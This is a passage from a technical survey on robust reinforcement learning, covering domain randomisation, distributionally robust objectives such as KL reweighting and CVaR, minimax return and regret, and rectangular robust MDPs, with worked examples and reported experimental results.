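| Training data | Stack cube | Mug in bin | Bowl on tray | Hang mug | Total |
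|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 4 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 26/80 |
| Real, plus uniform simulation | 2 | 3 | 15 | 3 | 23/80 |
| Real, plus the better method of selecting existing simulated data | 4 | 4 | 17 | 8 | 33/80 |
| Real, plus MetaGenSim | 14 | 14 | 19 | 11 | 58/80 |

MetaGenSim succeeded in 72.5% of trials and uniform simulation in 29%, a difference much too large to be chance. MetaGenSim also matched a simulator that experts had aligned by hand. Uniform simulation did worse than no simulation by three trials out of 80, which could easily be noise. The experiment shows that a few demonstrations can correct the visual and spatial distribution, but it didn't vary masses or friction, so it didn't test whether they can correct the dynamics.

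### How much data linear control needs

In the pendulum study, randomising around a fitted estimate never helped. Linear control shows why it sometimes should. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, estimate an unknown linear system by least squares from N experiments with random controls. They compare three ways of using the estimate:

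- The point-estimate method designs the best controller for the estimated system.
- Domain randomisation minimises the average cost over a uniform distribution on a confidence region around the estimate.
- Robust control minimises the largest regret over the same region.

In one example, the true system is x_{t+1} = 1.05x_t + u_t + w_t, the cost weights are 1 for the state and 1,000 for the control, and the estimate of the coefficient 1.05 is 1.01. The point-estimate controller has a gain of −0.0424, so the real system multiplies x by about 1.008 at each step. As a result, x grows and the long-run cost is infinite.

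If training averages the cost over coefficients between 0.95 and 1.07, the controller must stabilise every coefficient in that range, and the best gain is about −0.093. On the real system, this gain costs about 115 per step, compared with 112 for the best controller. Robust control also stabilises the system if its confidence region includes 1.05 and lies between 0.3 and 1.8.

Fujinami and colleagues prove the following upper bounds on the excess cost over the best controller, leaving out constants and smaller terms:

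| Method | Excess cost | Main factor in the number of experiments needed before the bound applies |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomisation | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹ τ_B¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

F measures the information in one experiment, H measures how sharply the cost rises with errors in the estimate, and d is the number of unknown parameters. P and τ_B have the same meaning as in the convergence theorem for linear control. The radius r is how far the parameters can vary while a controller designed for one system still stabilises the rest.

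All three excess costs fall as 1/N, so four times as many experiments reduce them to about a quarter. No method can improve on tr(HF⁻¹)/N by more than a constant factor when N is large. Randomisation matches this rate because the width of the confidence region falls as 1/√N, and the extra cost of randomising is proportional to the square of that width. A band of fixed width, like those in the pendulum study, would leave a cost that more data couldn't remove. The bound for robust control can be up to d times larger. For example, if HF⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1, 0.1 and 0.1, its trace is 1.2 but d‖HF⁻¹‖ is 3.

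When data are scarce, the proofs show an advantage only for robust control. In the example above, P is about 112, so the factors in the last column are roughly 3 × 10²⁰ for the point estimate, 4 × 10²² for randomisation and 1.6 × 10⁸ for robust control. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments show a different order. On a system with three state variables, over 500 random seeds, randomisation and robust control both achieved stability with fewer experiments than the point estimate needed. With more data, randomisation overtook robust control and matched the point estimate. Randomisation also did better than the point estimate on a pendulum when data were few. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't prove that randomisation has this advantage, because they couldn't rule out a controller that does well on most of the confidence region but badly near the real system. The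 theory also assumes that the real system is linear, so it doesn't cover physics missing from the model.

### Estimating the distribution of repeated tasks

For a single robot, the fitted distribution should narrow as data accumulate. A website that serves a new user in every episode is different, because its users really do vary and the designer wants to learn how much. Simchowitz and colleagues study this problem for bandits with K arms, where each episode draws a new environment independently from the same unknown prior. When every reward is 0 or 1 and each arm's success probability has its own beta distribution (a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters), the procedure is:

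1. Divide T exploration episodes equally among the arms, and pull the assigned arm at least twice in each episode.
2. Estimate the two parameters of each arm's beta distribution from the mean and mean square of its number of successes per episode.
3. In later episodes, run Thompson sampling with the estimated prior.

The second pull is essential. Suppose one arm's success probability is uniform between 0 and 1 across users, while another's is always close to 0.5. Both arms succeed on half of all single pulls, so one pull per user could never distinguish them, however many users there were. But two pulls for the same user both succeed 1/3 of the time for the first arm and about 1/4 of the time for the second.

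With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated prior is within total variation distance ε of the true one if

T ≥ C K² ln(K/δ)/ε²,

where C depends on the true prior. By the prior-sensitivity bound, Thompson sampling then loses at most 2H²ε per episode of H steps, compared with using the true prior. For 6 arms, 10 steps and 95% confidence, limiting the loss to 1 requires ε = 0.005, and the formula gives about 6.9 million episodes times C. Doubling H while keeping the same limit on the loss would require 16 times as many.

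For Gaussian rewards with correlated arms, the number of episodes grows as K⁴/ε², or as K²/ε² if the correlations and variances are known. But in the earlier experiment with two groups of correlated arms, 5,000 exploration episodes were enough to bring later performance close to that achieved with the true prior, not counting reward lost during exploration. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that estimating the prior may be much harder in POMDPs.

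## How can training hedge against a distribution that is only roughly right?

A designer who has fitted or guessed a distribution usually expects its weights to be slightly wrong. Distributionally robust training allows for this by replacing the believed weights w with a set of nearby weights. It scores a policy by its lowest weighted return over that set:

max_π min_v Σ_m v_m J_m(π), where v can be any weights with KL(v‖w) ≤ κ.

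The radius κ determines how far the weights can move. With κ = 0, the objective is the ordinary weighted one. If κ is large enough to allow all the probability to be on any single environment, the objective becomes the unrestricted worst case. Other distances would also work, but the KL divergence gives a simple formula for the worst weights.

### Exponential reweighting

To find the worst weights for a fixed policy, we can charge a price of 1/β for each unit of KL divergence and minimise

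Σ_m v_m J_m + (1/β) Σ_m v_m ln(v_m/w_m),

with the weights v_m adding up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to v_m is the same for every environment, so ln(v_m/w_m) equals −βJ_m plus a constant. Therefore

v_m = w_m exp(−βJ_m) / Σ_k w_k exp(−βJ_k).

The method multiplies each believed weight by exp(−β × return) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At β = 0 the weights don't change, and as β grows they concentrate on the environment with the lowest return. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) shows that the KL divergence from the believed weights increases with β unless all the returns are equal. A bisection search can therefore find the β at which the divergence equals the budget κ.

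A designer can also fix β and leave out the budget. Substituting the worst weights into the expression above gives the penalised score

−(1/β) ln Σ_m w_m exp(−βJ_m).

For small β, this objective is roughly the average return minus β/2 times the variance of the returns across environments. Its gradient is Σ_m v_m ∇J_m, so training is ordinary policy gradient with v_m in place of w_m, except that the weights must be recalculated as the policy changes. A later section covers whether such training converges.

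Take policies A, B and C again, with a believed weight of 0.7 on E1 and β = 0.2. For A, which earns 10 in E1 and 0 in E2, the penalised score is

−5 ln(0.7e⁻² + 0.3) ≈ 4.65.

For C, which earns 6 and 5, it is

−5 ln(0.7e^(−1.2) + 0.3e⁻¹) ≈ 5.68.

The plain averages are 7 for A and 5.7 for C, so the hedge changes the choice from A to C. The reweighting lowers E1's weight from 0.7 to 0.24 for A, but only to 0.66 for C, because C earns nearly the same in both environments. C scores higher than A once β exceeds about 0.11. That threshold depends on the units of reward. If every reward doubled, halving β would give the same weights.

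### The worst fraction of environments

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of environments under the believed distribution. It is also a distributionally robust objective, because it allows each environment's weight to grow by a factor of at most 1/α. With α = 0.5, the weight on E2 can rise from 0.3 to 0.6, so A scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 and C scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4.

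| Objective, with a belief of 0.7 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Penalised score, β = 0.2 | 4.65 | 1.37 | 5.68 |
| Lowest average with κ = 0.192 | 4.0 | 0.43 | 5.4 |
| CVaR, worst half | 4.0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Worst environment | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

CVaR depends only on the worst fraction. At α = 0.3, C scores 5, and so would a policy that earned 5 in E2 and 100 in E1. The exponential weights give some weight to every environment whose believed weight is positive. But both objectives need a believed distribution, and neither can give any weight to an environment whose believed weight is zero.

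Both are also harder to estimate than a plain average. With 240 sampled environments and α = 0.1, only 24 contribute to CVaR. If returns vary as much in the tail as elsewhere, the random error is about three times that of an average over all 240. With ten environments, CVaR depends only on the worst one.

Small samples also make a policy look safer than it is. If a designer estimates A's penalised score from one sampled environment, the estimate is the return in that environment, which is 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The estimate averages 7, although the true score is 4.65. Small samples inflate estimates of CVaR too.

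### Earlier methods

*Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2018) uses "soft-robust" to mean the ordinary objective, a weighted average of returns across environments. The paper argues that worst-case training is too cautious. Averaging avoids that problem, but it ignores how much returns vary between environments and needs accurate weights, so it doesn't hedge against wrong ones as the name suggests.

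Derman and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a local optimum, but the proof requires the average return across environments to equal the return in the averaged model. The two can differ when the environment stays fixed, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts, so the proof doesn't cover domain randomisation with one environment per episode.

*Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (2020) added a constraint on entropic risk, another name for the penalised score. It proposed gradient and actor-critic algorithms but left their theoretical analysis to future work.

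Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied CVaR to simulated robots. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Draw 240 environments from the distribution and run one episode in each.
2. Keep the episodes whose returns fall in the lowest fraction ε.
3. Update the policy using only those episodes.

One episode per environment can't separate a difficult environment from bad luck, so the selected episodes include some of each. Small values of ε also made learning unstable, because the policy rarely saw what success looked like. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all the episodes for the first 100 rounds and only on the worst ones for the next 100. They then tested policies for Hopper, the one-legged robot, on a grid of physical parameters:

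| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment with average parameters | 1710 | 414 | 352 |
| All episodes, ε = 1 | 3224 | 1354 | 1198 |
| ε = 0.5 | 3122 | 1196 | 984 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3097 | 1833 | 1527 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3063 | 2848 | 1618 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2889 | 2633 | 1662 |

Training on varied environments produced most of the gain in mean return. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Reducing it further to 0.05 lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely improved the 5th, perhaps because each update used only 12 episodes. At ε = 0.5, the hedge made the mean and both percentiles worse.

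EPOpt can update the distribution with data from the target system. In a test where the target was far from the initial distribution, it found a good policy after 11 target episodes. EPOpt has no convergence proof for its neural-network policies.

### Robust adversarial policy optimisation

Kim and Sreenath apply exponential reweighting to a finite collection of K simulators with different physical parameters. Their method, RAPO, combines it with a second hedge, which makes each step's outcome more pessimistic. Both hedges use a critic, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each state. A round of training has four steps:

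1. Run the current policy in the nominal environment and record the states and actions.
2. Draw several possible next states for each action, choosing simulators according to their current weights. Replace the average of the critic's values for these states with a penalised score like the one above. A second network, AdvNet, chooses how pessimistic this score should be for each state and action, within a KL budget of ε.
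3. Update the policy and the critic towards these pessimistic values.
4. Take one step in every simulator from a sample of the recorded states. Score each simulator by the critic's average value for the next states, and recalculate the weights within a KL budget of κ.

Each simulator's score is an estimate, from a critic that all the simulators share, of how good the state is after a single step, not the return J_m in the formula. The scores could therefore rank the simulators differently than full episodes would, for example if a fault does little harm at first but the harm builds up over time. The second hedge also lets the dynamics change at every step, whereas a robot's mass normally stays the same for the whole episode. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge this difference and test their policies with fixed parameters.

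The main experiment scaled the mass, inertia, friction or motor torque of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, one at a time by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, with five random seeds per setting. Within the range treated as familiar, 0.8 to 1.2, RAPO performed about as well as PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, trained without randomisation. Outside that range, RAPO had higher returns than PPO with or without domain randomisation, EPOpt, and RARL, which trains a second policy to disturb the first.

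They also trained a simulated quadrotor to carry a load on a cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test doubled both limits, to 0.5 kg and 1 m, and doubled the range of the random disturbances:

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, familiar conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
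| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The tracking errors exclude crashed episodes, which probably makes the methods that crashed more often look more accurate than they were. RAPO's lead in tracking is therefore convincing for this simulator. The crash rates are less certain because they come from only 20 episodes. A policy with a true crash rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of completing all 20.

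In the ablations, removing either AdvNet or the reweighting lowered returns in unfamiliar conditions, and removing both lowered them the most. The version without AdvNet still calculated the pessimism level, using a slower numerical search that stopped early, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of the second hedge itself.

Using more simulators raised the return, but going from 16 to 32 made little difference. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the normalised return rose from 0.50 with four simulators to 0.62 with 16, and was 0.61 with 32. On Walker2d it still rose slightly, from 0.73 with 16 to 0.75 with 32.

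Kim and Sreenath prove that the calculation of a policy's robust value converges to a unique answer as long as AdvNet's output stays fixed, even if that output is inaccurate. They also prove that using K sampled simulators instead of the full family adds an error of order 1/√K to the robust value. They claim the same rate for the best β in a related theorem, but their proof gives only K^(−1/4). None of these results shows that the full training loop converges, because the policy, the critic, AdvNet and the weights all change together.

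### Generating new environments near the sample

Reweighting can't prepare a policy for an object that is missing from the training set. The Wasserstein distance can account for such objects because it measures how far, on average, probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For the two ranges of friction used earlier, 0.50 to 0.60 and 0.61 to 0.71, it is 0.11, although the KL divergence is infinite. The distributions within a small Wasserstein distance of the training sample therefore include some that give probability to environments similar to the sampled ones but not identical.

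This requires a distance between individual environments. Friction coefficients have an obvious one, but photographs and three-dimensional objects don't. Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, learn a distance with a method called DRAGEN:

1. Measure the current policy's cost in every training environment.
2. Train a network to compress each environment into a short vector z, reconstruct the environment from z, and predict its cost. Limit how quickly the predicted cost can change as z changes.
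3. Start from the vector z₀ of an existing environment and follow the gradient of Ĉ(z) − λ‖z − z₀‖, where Ĉ is the predicted cost and λ is the price of moving away.
4. Convert the new vectors into environments, add them to the training set, retrain the policy, and repeat.

The limit in step 2 keeps environments with very different costs far apart, so moving a long way from one environment to another should change something that matters for the task. For a grasping robot, this might be the shape of a mug's opening, but not the mug's colour.

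In one experiment, a pendulum with a camera had to balance itself by looking at a handwritten digit on the wall. Ren and Majumdar trained policies on one collection of handwriting and tested them on another. DRAGEN did best for six of the seven digits, although its lead for one of them was tiny. For the digit 6, its normalised reward was 0.842, compared with 0.733 without added images. Without the limit in step 2, the reward was 0.789. Moving the vectors at random instead of towards higher cost gave 0.755, about the same as ordinary image noise.

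They also tested grasping on a real robot arm, using 40 household objects and three trained policies per method:

| Training objects | Successful grasps |
|---|---|
| Original objects only | 101/120 |
| Plus randomly assembled shapes (domain randomisation) | 108/120 |
| Plus an existing set of difficult objects | 109/120 |
| Plus objects from DRAGEN | 116/120 |

The 15-grasp improvement over the original objects is substantial. The eight-grasp lead over domain randomisation is weaker evidence, since all the policies were tested on the same 40 objects.

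DRAGEN has no convergence proof for its training loop. Ren and Majumdar bound the worst-case average cost, but the bound applies to the predicted cost, so the real cost can be higher if the predictor is wrong about a new object.

### What hedging costs

If the belief was accurate, hedging cannot raise the average return. Choosing C instead of A lowers the average return by 7 − 5.7 = 1.3 if the true weight is 0.7, but raises it by 1.4 if the true weight is 0.4.

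Hedging can lower the average return under the believed weights by only a limited amount. Suppose the returns of the best policy for those weights vary by at most B across environments. By Pinsker's inequality, moving the weights within the KL limit κ lowers that policy's average by at most B√(κ/2). The hedged policy's lowest average over weights within the limit is at least as high as that policy's. Since the believed weights are within the limit, the hedged policy's average under them is at most B√(κ/2) below the best possible. For κ = 0.192 and B = 10, this bound is 3.1, compared with the actual loss of 1.3.

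A KL budget of ε at every step can reduce a policy's value much more, because its effects add up over the episode. For rewards between 0 and 1, Kim and Sreenath bound the reduction by γ√(2ε)/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, this bound is below 100, the largest possible value, only if ε is less than about 0.00005.

Hedging lowered performance in familiar conditions in some experiments but not in others. In another of Ren and Majumdar's pendulum tasks, DRAGEN lowered the reward on the training images from 0.892 to 0.858 but raised it on all four sets of altered images. In the grasping task, it raised the training reward from 0.890 to 0.911, perhaps because the new objects made a useful curriculum. For the quadrotor, RAPO's tracking error in familiar conditions was almost the same as PPO's, while EPOpt's was 21% higher.

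A designer who can say how likely each error is can maximise the average return without a robust objective. If the weight on E1 is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.4, the average weight is 0.55, and C already maximises the ordinary weighted objective at that weight. Hedging with a set of weights makes more sense if the designer can't assign those probabilities, or if a low return would do more harm than a high return would do good.

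### Choosing the radius

When the weights come from observed frequencies, the radius κ can be chosen based on the amount of data. For M environments and N independent observations, a standard large-sample approximation sets κ to the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2N. With two environments, κ is 3.84/(2N).

Suppose a designer has seen E1 in 7 of 10 deployments. The radius is then 0.192, which allows the weight on E1 to fall to 0.4, so the designer should hedge by choosing C. If the designer has instead seen E1 in 70 of 100 deployments, the radius is 0.019 and the weight can fall only to about 0.61. A's lowest average is then 6.1 and C's is 5.6, so the hedged choice is A. As data accumulate, the radius shrinks and hedging sacrifices less average performance. But this calculation covers only sampling error and gives no protection if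 future deployments differ from past ones.

When no such data exist, the designer can compare several radii in tests. DRAGEN replaces the radius with a target for how much harder each new environment should be, as a percentage of the range of predicted costs. For the digit 6, the results were:

| Target increase in predicted cost | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward on new handwriting | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.842 | 0.654 | 0.514 |

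At 40% and above, the policy did worse than one trained without added images, because the generated images were too difficult and training became unstable. These scores come from the same handwriting as the main comparison, so the 20% setting may look slightly better than it would on new images.

The test environments should differ from the training environments in the ways that deployment environments might. If the test environments are drawn from the believed distribution, the comparison will usually favour little or no hedging, however wrong that distribution is.

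## What should be optimised when no distribution is available?

The hedges in the previous section all start from believed weights. A designer may not have any, for example if a robot is going to a kind of site that nobody has recorded. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, connect this problem to what decision theorists call decisions under ignorance. They match three training methods to three classical rules:

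- **Uniform weights.** Give every environment the same weight and maximise the average return. This is Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, and domain randomisation over a uniform range follows it.
- **Worst-case return.** Maximise the return in the environment where the policy does worst, max_π min_m J_m(π). This is Wald's maximin rule.
- **Worst-case regret.** Minimise the largest regret, min_π max_m [J_m* − J_m(π)], where J_m* is the best return in environment m. This is Savage's minimax regret rule.

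### Uniform weights are an assumption

As the earlier example with masses showed, a uniform distribution depends on the scale the designer chooses. That choice can also decide which policy is best. Suppose a robot's motor takes between 0.1 and 1 second to respond. The robot behaves as in E1 if the response time is above 0.3 seconds, and as in E2 otherwise. The designer could describe the same motors by their response time, by its logarithm, or by their response rate, which is 1 divided by the response time and runs from 1 to 10 per second. Policies A, B and C from the first section then rank as follows:

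| Quantity drawn uniformly | Probability of E1 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.78 | A |
| Logarithm of response time | 0.52 | C |
| Response rate | 0.26 | B |

Each of the three policies is best under one of these "uniform" distributions, and nothing about the motors makes one description more correct than the others.

Uniform weights can also make important environments extremely rare. Dennis and colleagues point out that placing obstacles at random in a maze is unlikely to produce walls. If a wall needs ten particular squares blocked, and each square is blocked with probability 1/4, about one maze in a million contains that wall.

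### The two worst-case criteria

The other two rules need a list of possible environments but no weights. In the example with A, B and C, the best return is 10 in E1 and 8 in E2, which gives the regrets in the last two columns. The designer can also choose a policy at random before the episode, so the table includes two mixtures:

| Choice | Return in E1 | Return in E2 | Regret in E1 | Regret in E2 |
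|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C with probability 8/9, B with 1/9 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 2.67 |
| C with probability 8/9, A with 1/9 | 6.44 | 4.44 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

C is the best single policy by either criterion, but a mixture does better. If the designer chooses C with probability c and B otherwise, the expected returns are 6c in E1 and 8 − 3c in E2. The worst-case return, which is the smaller of the two, is highest when they are equal, at c = 8/9, where it is 16/3, or about 5.33.

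For regret, A is the useful policy to mix with C. Choosing C with probability c and A otherwise gives an expected regret of 4c in E1 and 8 − 5c in E2. The two regrets are also equal at c = 8/9, where the worst-case regret is 32/9, or about 3.56.

Both guarantees are averages over the random choice. The first mixture has a 1/9 chance of drawing B, which earns nothing in E1. The owner of a single robot might therefore prefer C, which earns at least 5 in either environment.

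The two criteria select different mixtures because the best possible return is higher in E1 than in E2. The first mixture earns the same return in both environments, which is 4.67 below the best possible in E1 but only 2.67 below the best possible in E2. Minimising the worst-case regret makes these shortfalls equal, which requires a higher return in E1 and a lower one in E2.

If every policy earned an extra 10 in E2, no policy would do worse there than in E1, so A would have the best worst-case return. The regrets and the choice based on them would stay the same. Worst-case return makes more sense if a low return is harmful in itself, for instance because the robot breaks, while regret makes more sense if even the best policy earns less in some environments than in others.

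### Worst-case distributions

Any set of weights limits what a policy can guarantee. A policy's lowest return can't exceed its weighted average, and that average can't exceed the best weighted average:

min_m J_m(π) ≤ J_w(π) ≤ max_π′ J_w(π′).

At w = 0.5, for example, C has the best weighted return, 5.5, so no policy can guarantee more than 5.5. A designer who can solve the ordinary weighted problem can therefore check how close a policy is to the best possible guarantee.

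The worst-case distribution gives the lowest such limit. In the example, the best weighted return is the largest of 10w, 8(1 − w) and 5 + w. This maximum is lowest at w = 1/3, where B and C both average 16/3. The mixture of B and C guarantees 16/3, so no other mixture can guarantee more.

At any w, the lowest average regret is a lower bound on the worst-case regret. This bound is highest at w = 5/9, where A and C both have an average regret of 32/9. Neither worst-case distribution is uniform, and the two differ because the criteria penalise different things.

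The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the best guarantee equals the limit set by the worst-case distribution. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) show that this equality holds for both return and regret for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a fixed number of steps. The result requires policies that can use their history and choose actions at random. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to infinite families with continuous priors.

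The theorem can fail for memoryless policies. In the earlier problem with two rooms, turning right twice earns a reward of 11 in one environment, and turning left twice earns 8 in the other. The worst-case distribution limits the guarantee to 88/19, or about 4.6. But a memoryless policy has to randomise separately in each room, so it often turns right once and left once, and it can guarantee only about 2.3. A policy that remembers its first turn can repeat it in the second room and reach 4.6.

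Knowing the worst-case distribution isn't enough to find the minimax policy. At w = 1/3, B and C have the same weighted return, so ordinary training on that distribution could produce B, which earns 0 in E1. Kleine Buening and colleagues stress that the minimax policy may have to be a mixture of policies that tie under the worst-case distribution, so the designer needs to find the right mixture as well as the right weights.

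### Experiments against uniform priors

Kleine Buening and colleagues also searched numerically for the worst-case prior, the one with the highest regret. For bandits with two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, it was close to a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution for each arm's success probability. This distribution puts slightly more weight on success probabilities near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). The worst-case prior changed with the number of arms and the discount factor.

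They then generated five sets of 16 random MDPs and compared the minimax-regret policy with the best policy for uniform weights. The minimax policy had a significantly lower worst-case regret. This is expected because the policy is chosen to minimise it, so the result mainly shows that the computation works and that the difference isn't negligible.

A harder test used an infinite family of MDPs with five states, two actions and 1,000 steps. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the policy and the prior against each other by gradient steps. They then compared the minimax policy with policies trained for the uniform prior and for the worst-case prior. The six test priors included the uniform prior, the approximate worst-case prior, two priors between them, and a prior concentrated on a standard exploration problem called Chain. The minimax policy was the most robust across all six. This is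 better evidence because several of the test priors were not used in training, but testing six priors can't establish the worst case over an infinite family.

In an earlier paper, *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014) were less optimistic about large problems. They concluded that finding such policies seemed achievable for small problems but saw no useful procedure for larger ones. They also suggested that designers with some data could compromise by considering only the priors that agree with an observed statistic and guarding against the worst of those.

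### Rectangular robust problems

A robust MDP starts from a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a list of environments, and the aim is to maximise the worst-case return over that set. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that this problem is strongly NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones. Most of the theory therefore assumes that the set is rectangular, meaning that an adversary can choose different parts of the environment separately.

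*The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) defines the two common versions of rectangularity. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the worst transition probabilities independently for each state and action. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses independently for each state, but the choices for different actions in the same state can depend on each other.

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, backward induction works again. If 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities for action a in state s, the recursion is

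V_t(s) = max_a min_{p∈𝒫(s,a)} [r(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′) V_{t+1}(s′)].

The adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, so the algorithm can find each choice separately. For example, if there are 10 environments with 20 states and 2 actions, picking transition probabilities from any of the 10 for each state and action gives 10^40 possible environments, but the algorithm has to check only 20 × 2 × 10 = 400 cases in each backward step.

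For discounted problems with (s,a)-rectangular sets, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) states that there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and uses only the current state. With s-rectangular sets, the best policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes rectangularity as necessary for recursions of this kind and for one policy to be optimal from every starting state.

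The drawback of rectangularity is that the adversary can build environments that could not exist. Suppose a task has two stages and gives a reward of 1 if both succeed. The success probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5 in one environment and 0.5 and 0.9 in the other, so the task is worth 0.45 in both. A rectangular adversary can choose 0.5 for both stages, which reduces the value to 0.25. If the alternative is a guaranteed reward of 0.4, a policy optimised against this adversary takes it, although attempting the task is better in both real environments.

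Rectangularity can also remove the benefit of learning about the environment. In the win-or-lose version of the swapped payoffs, a policy with memory can choose its first action at random, learn from the result which action wins, and get an expected return of 99.5 over 100 steps in both environments. But the rectangular set built from those environments includes an environment where both actions always lose, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0.

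A rectangular set that contains all the real environments still gives a valid guarantee, because the extra environments can only lower the worst-case return. But *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) calls such sets "quite conservative", particularly if the transition probabilities in different states depend on common causes. It proposes a model in which a few underlying factors determine all the transition probabilities. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that if these factors can vary independently, a suitable (s,a)-rectangular set gives a policy's exact worst case. In the two-stage example, the success probabilities are linked, so this method doesn't apply.

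### Hopeless environments

Worst-case return has a more basic problem that doesn't depend on rectangularity. If we add an environment E3 in which every policy earns 0, every policy in the example has a worst-case return of 0, and the criterion can't distinguish A, B and C from a policy that does nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues concentrate on regret for this reason. No policy could have done better in E3, so it adds no regret, and the mixture of A and C is still the best choice.

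Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret handles such cases well if the returns for success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose that successes give returns between 8 and 10, failures give returns between 0 and 2, and some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible. That policy's regret is at most 2 in any environment, solvable or not. A policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret of at least 6 in that environment. Minimising the worst-case regret therefore selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The assumption that such a policy exists is strong. It does not hold if two environments look the same but need different actions, as in the earlier problem of choosing a door.

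Another solution is to maximise worst-case return over only the environments where an adequate return is possible. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines an environment as feasible if some policy can earn a return of at least λ in it. The paper's method, FARR, uses an adversary that can choose any environment but incurs a large penalty for choosing an infeasible one.

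One test of FARR used Lava World, a gridworld with a hidden goal and a small platform surrounded by lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step, for up to 20 steps, and 15 points if it enters the lava. If the goal is in the lava, jumping in immediately loses fewer points than searching the platform. Training for the unrestricted worst case taught the agent to jump in immediately. So did training with uniform weights, because most of the possible goal positions were in the lava. Regret training used mostly reachable goals, but its worst-case return on those goals was still below the best possible. FARR achieved the highest worst-case return on the reachable goals.

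Lanier and colleagues also trained three simulated robots under horizontal forces, with three values of λ for each. Ordinary worst-case training consistently failed because the adversary chose forces that no policy could overcome. Uniform and regret training worked well for only some values of λ, while FARR worked for all of them. FARR had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method given λ, and the test measured the worst-case return over the feasible set that λ defines.

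The threshold λ is also an assumption. With E1, E2 and E3, setting λ = 5 excludes only E3, so the best choice is again the mixture of B and C. Setting λ = 9 also excludes E2, where the best return is 8, and A becomes the best choice. FARR also has to train a separate policy in each environment to estimate whether the best return there reaches λ.

### Problems with regret

Minimax regret requires the exact best return in every environment, not just a threshold. For a short list of tabular MDPs, backward induction finds these returns with little computation. In larger problems, the designer has to estimate them, for example by training a second policy and using its return, as Dennis and colleagues do. If the second policy falls short of the best return, the estimated regret is too low, and training may neglect an environment where the first policy still has much to learn.

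The minimax-regret choice can also depend on a policy that nobody would use. Suppose a policy D earns 20 in E1 and −100 in E2. The best return in E1 rises from 10 to 20, which raises the worst-case regret of A to 10 and that of C to 14. If the designer has to pick a single policy, the minimax-regret choice is now A instead of C, even though A and C earn the same returns as before and D's own worst-case regret is 108. Adding D does not change which policy has the best worst-case return.

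Training for minimax regret can also stop too early. Consider two mazes that look identical. One has a prize worth 1 on the left, and the other has the same prize on the right. If the agent has one attempt, the best it can do is choose at random, with a regret of 0.5 in each. Suppose that in a third maze, which looks different, the agent earns 0.6 when it could earn 1, a regret of 0.4. The worst-case regret over the three mazes is then 0.5, which is as low as possible. An adversary that looks for the highest regret never chooses the third maze, where the agent could still improve.

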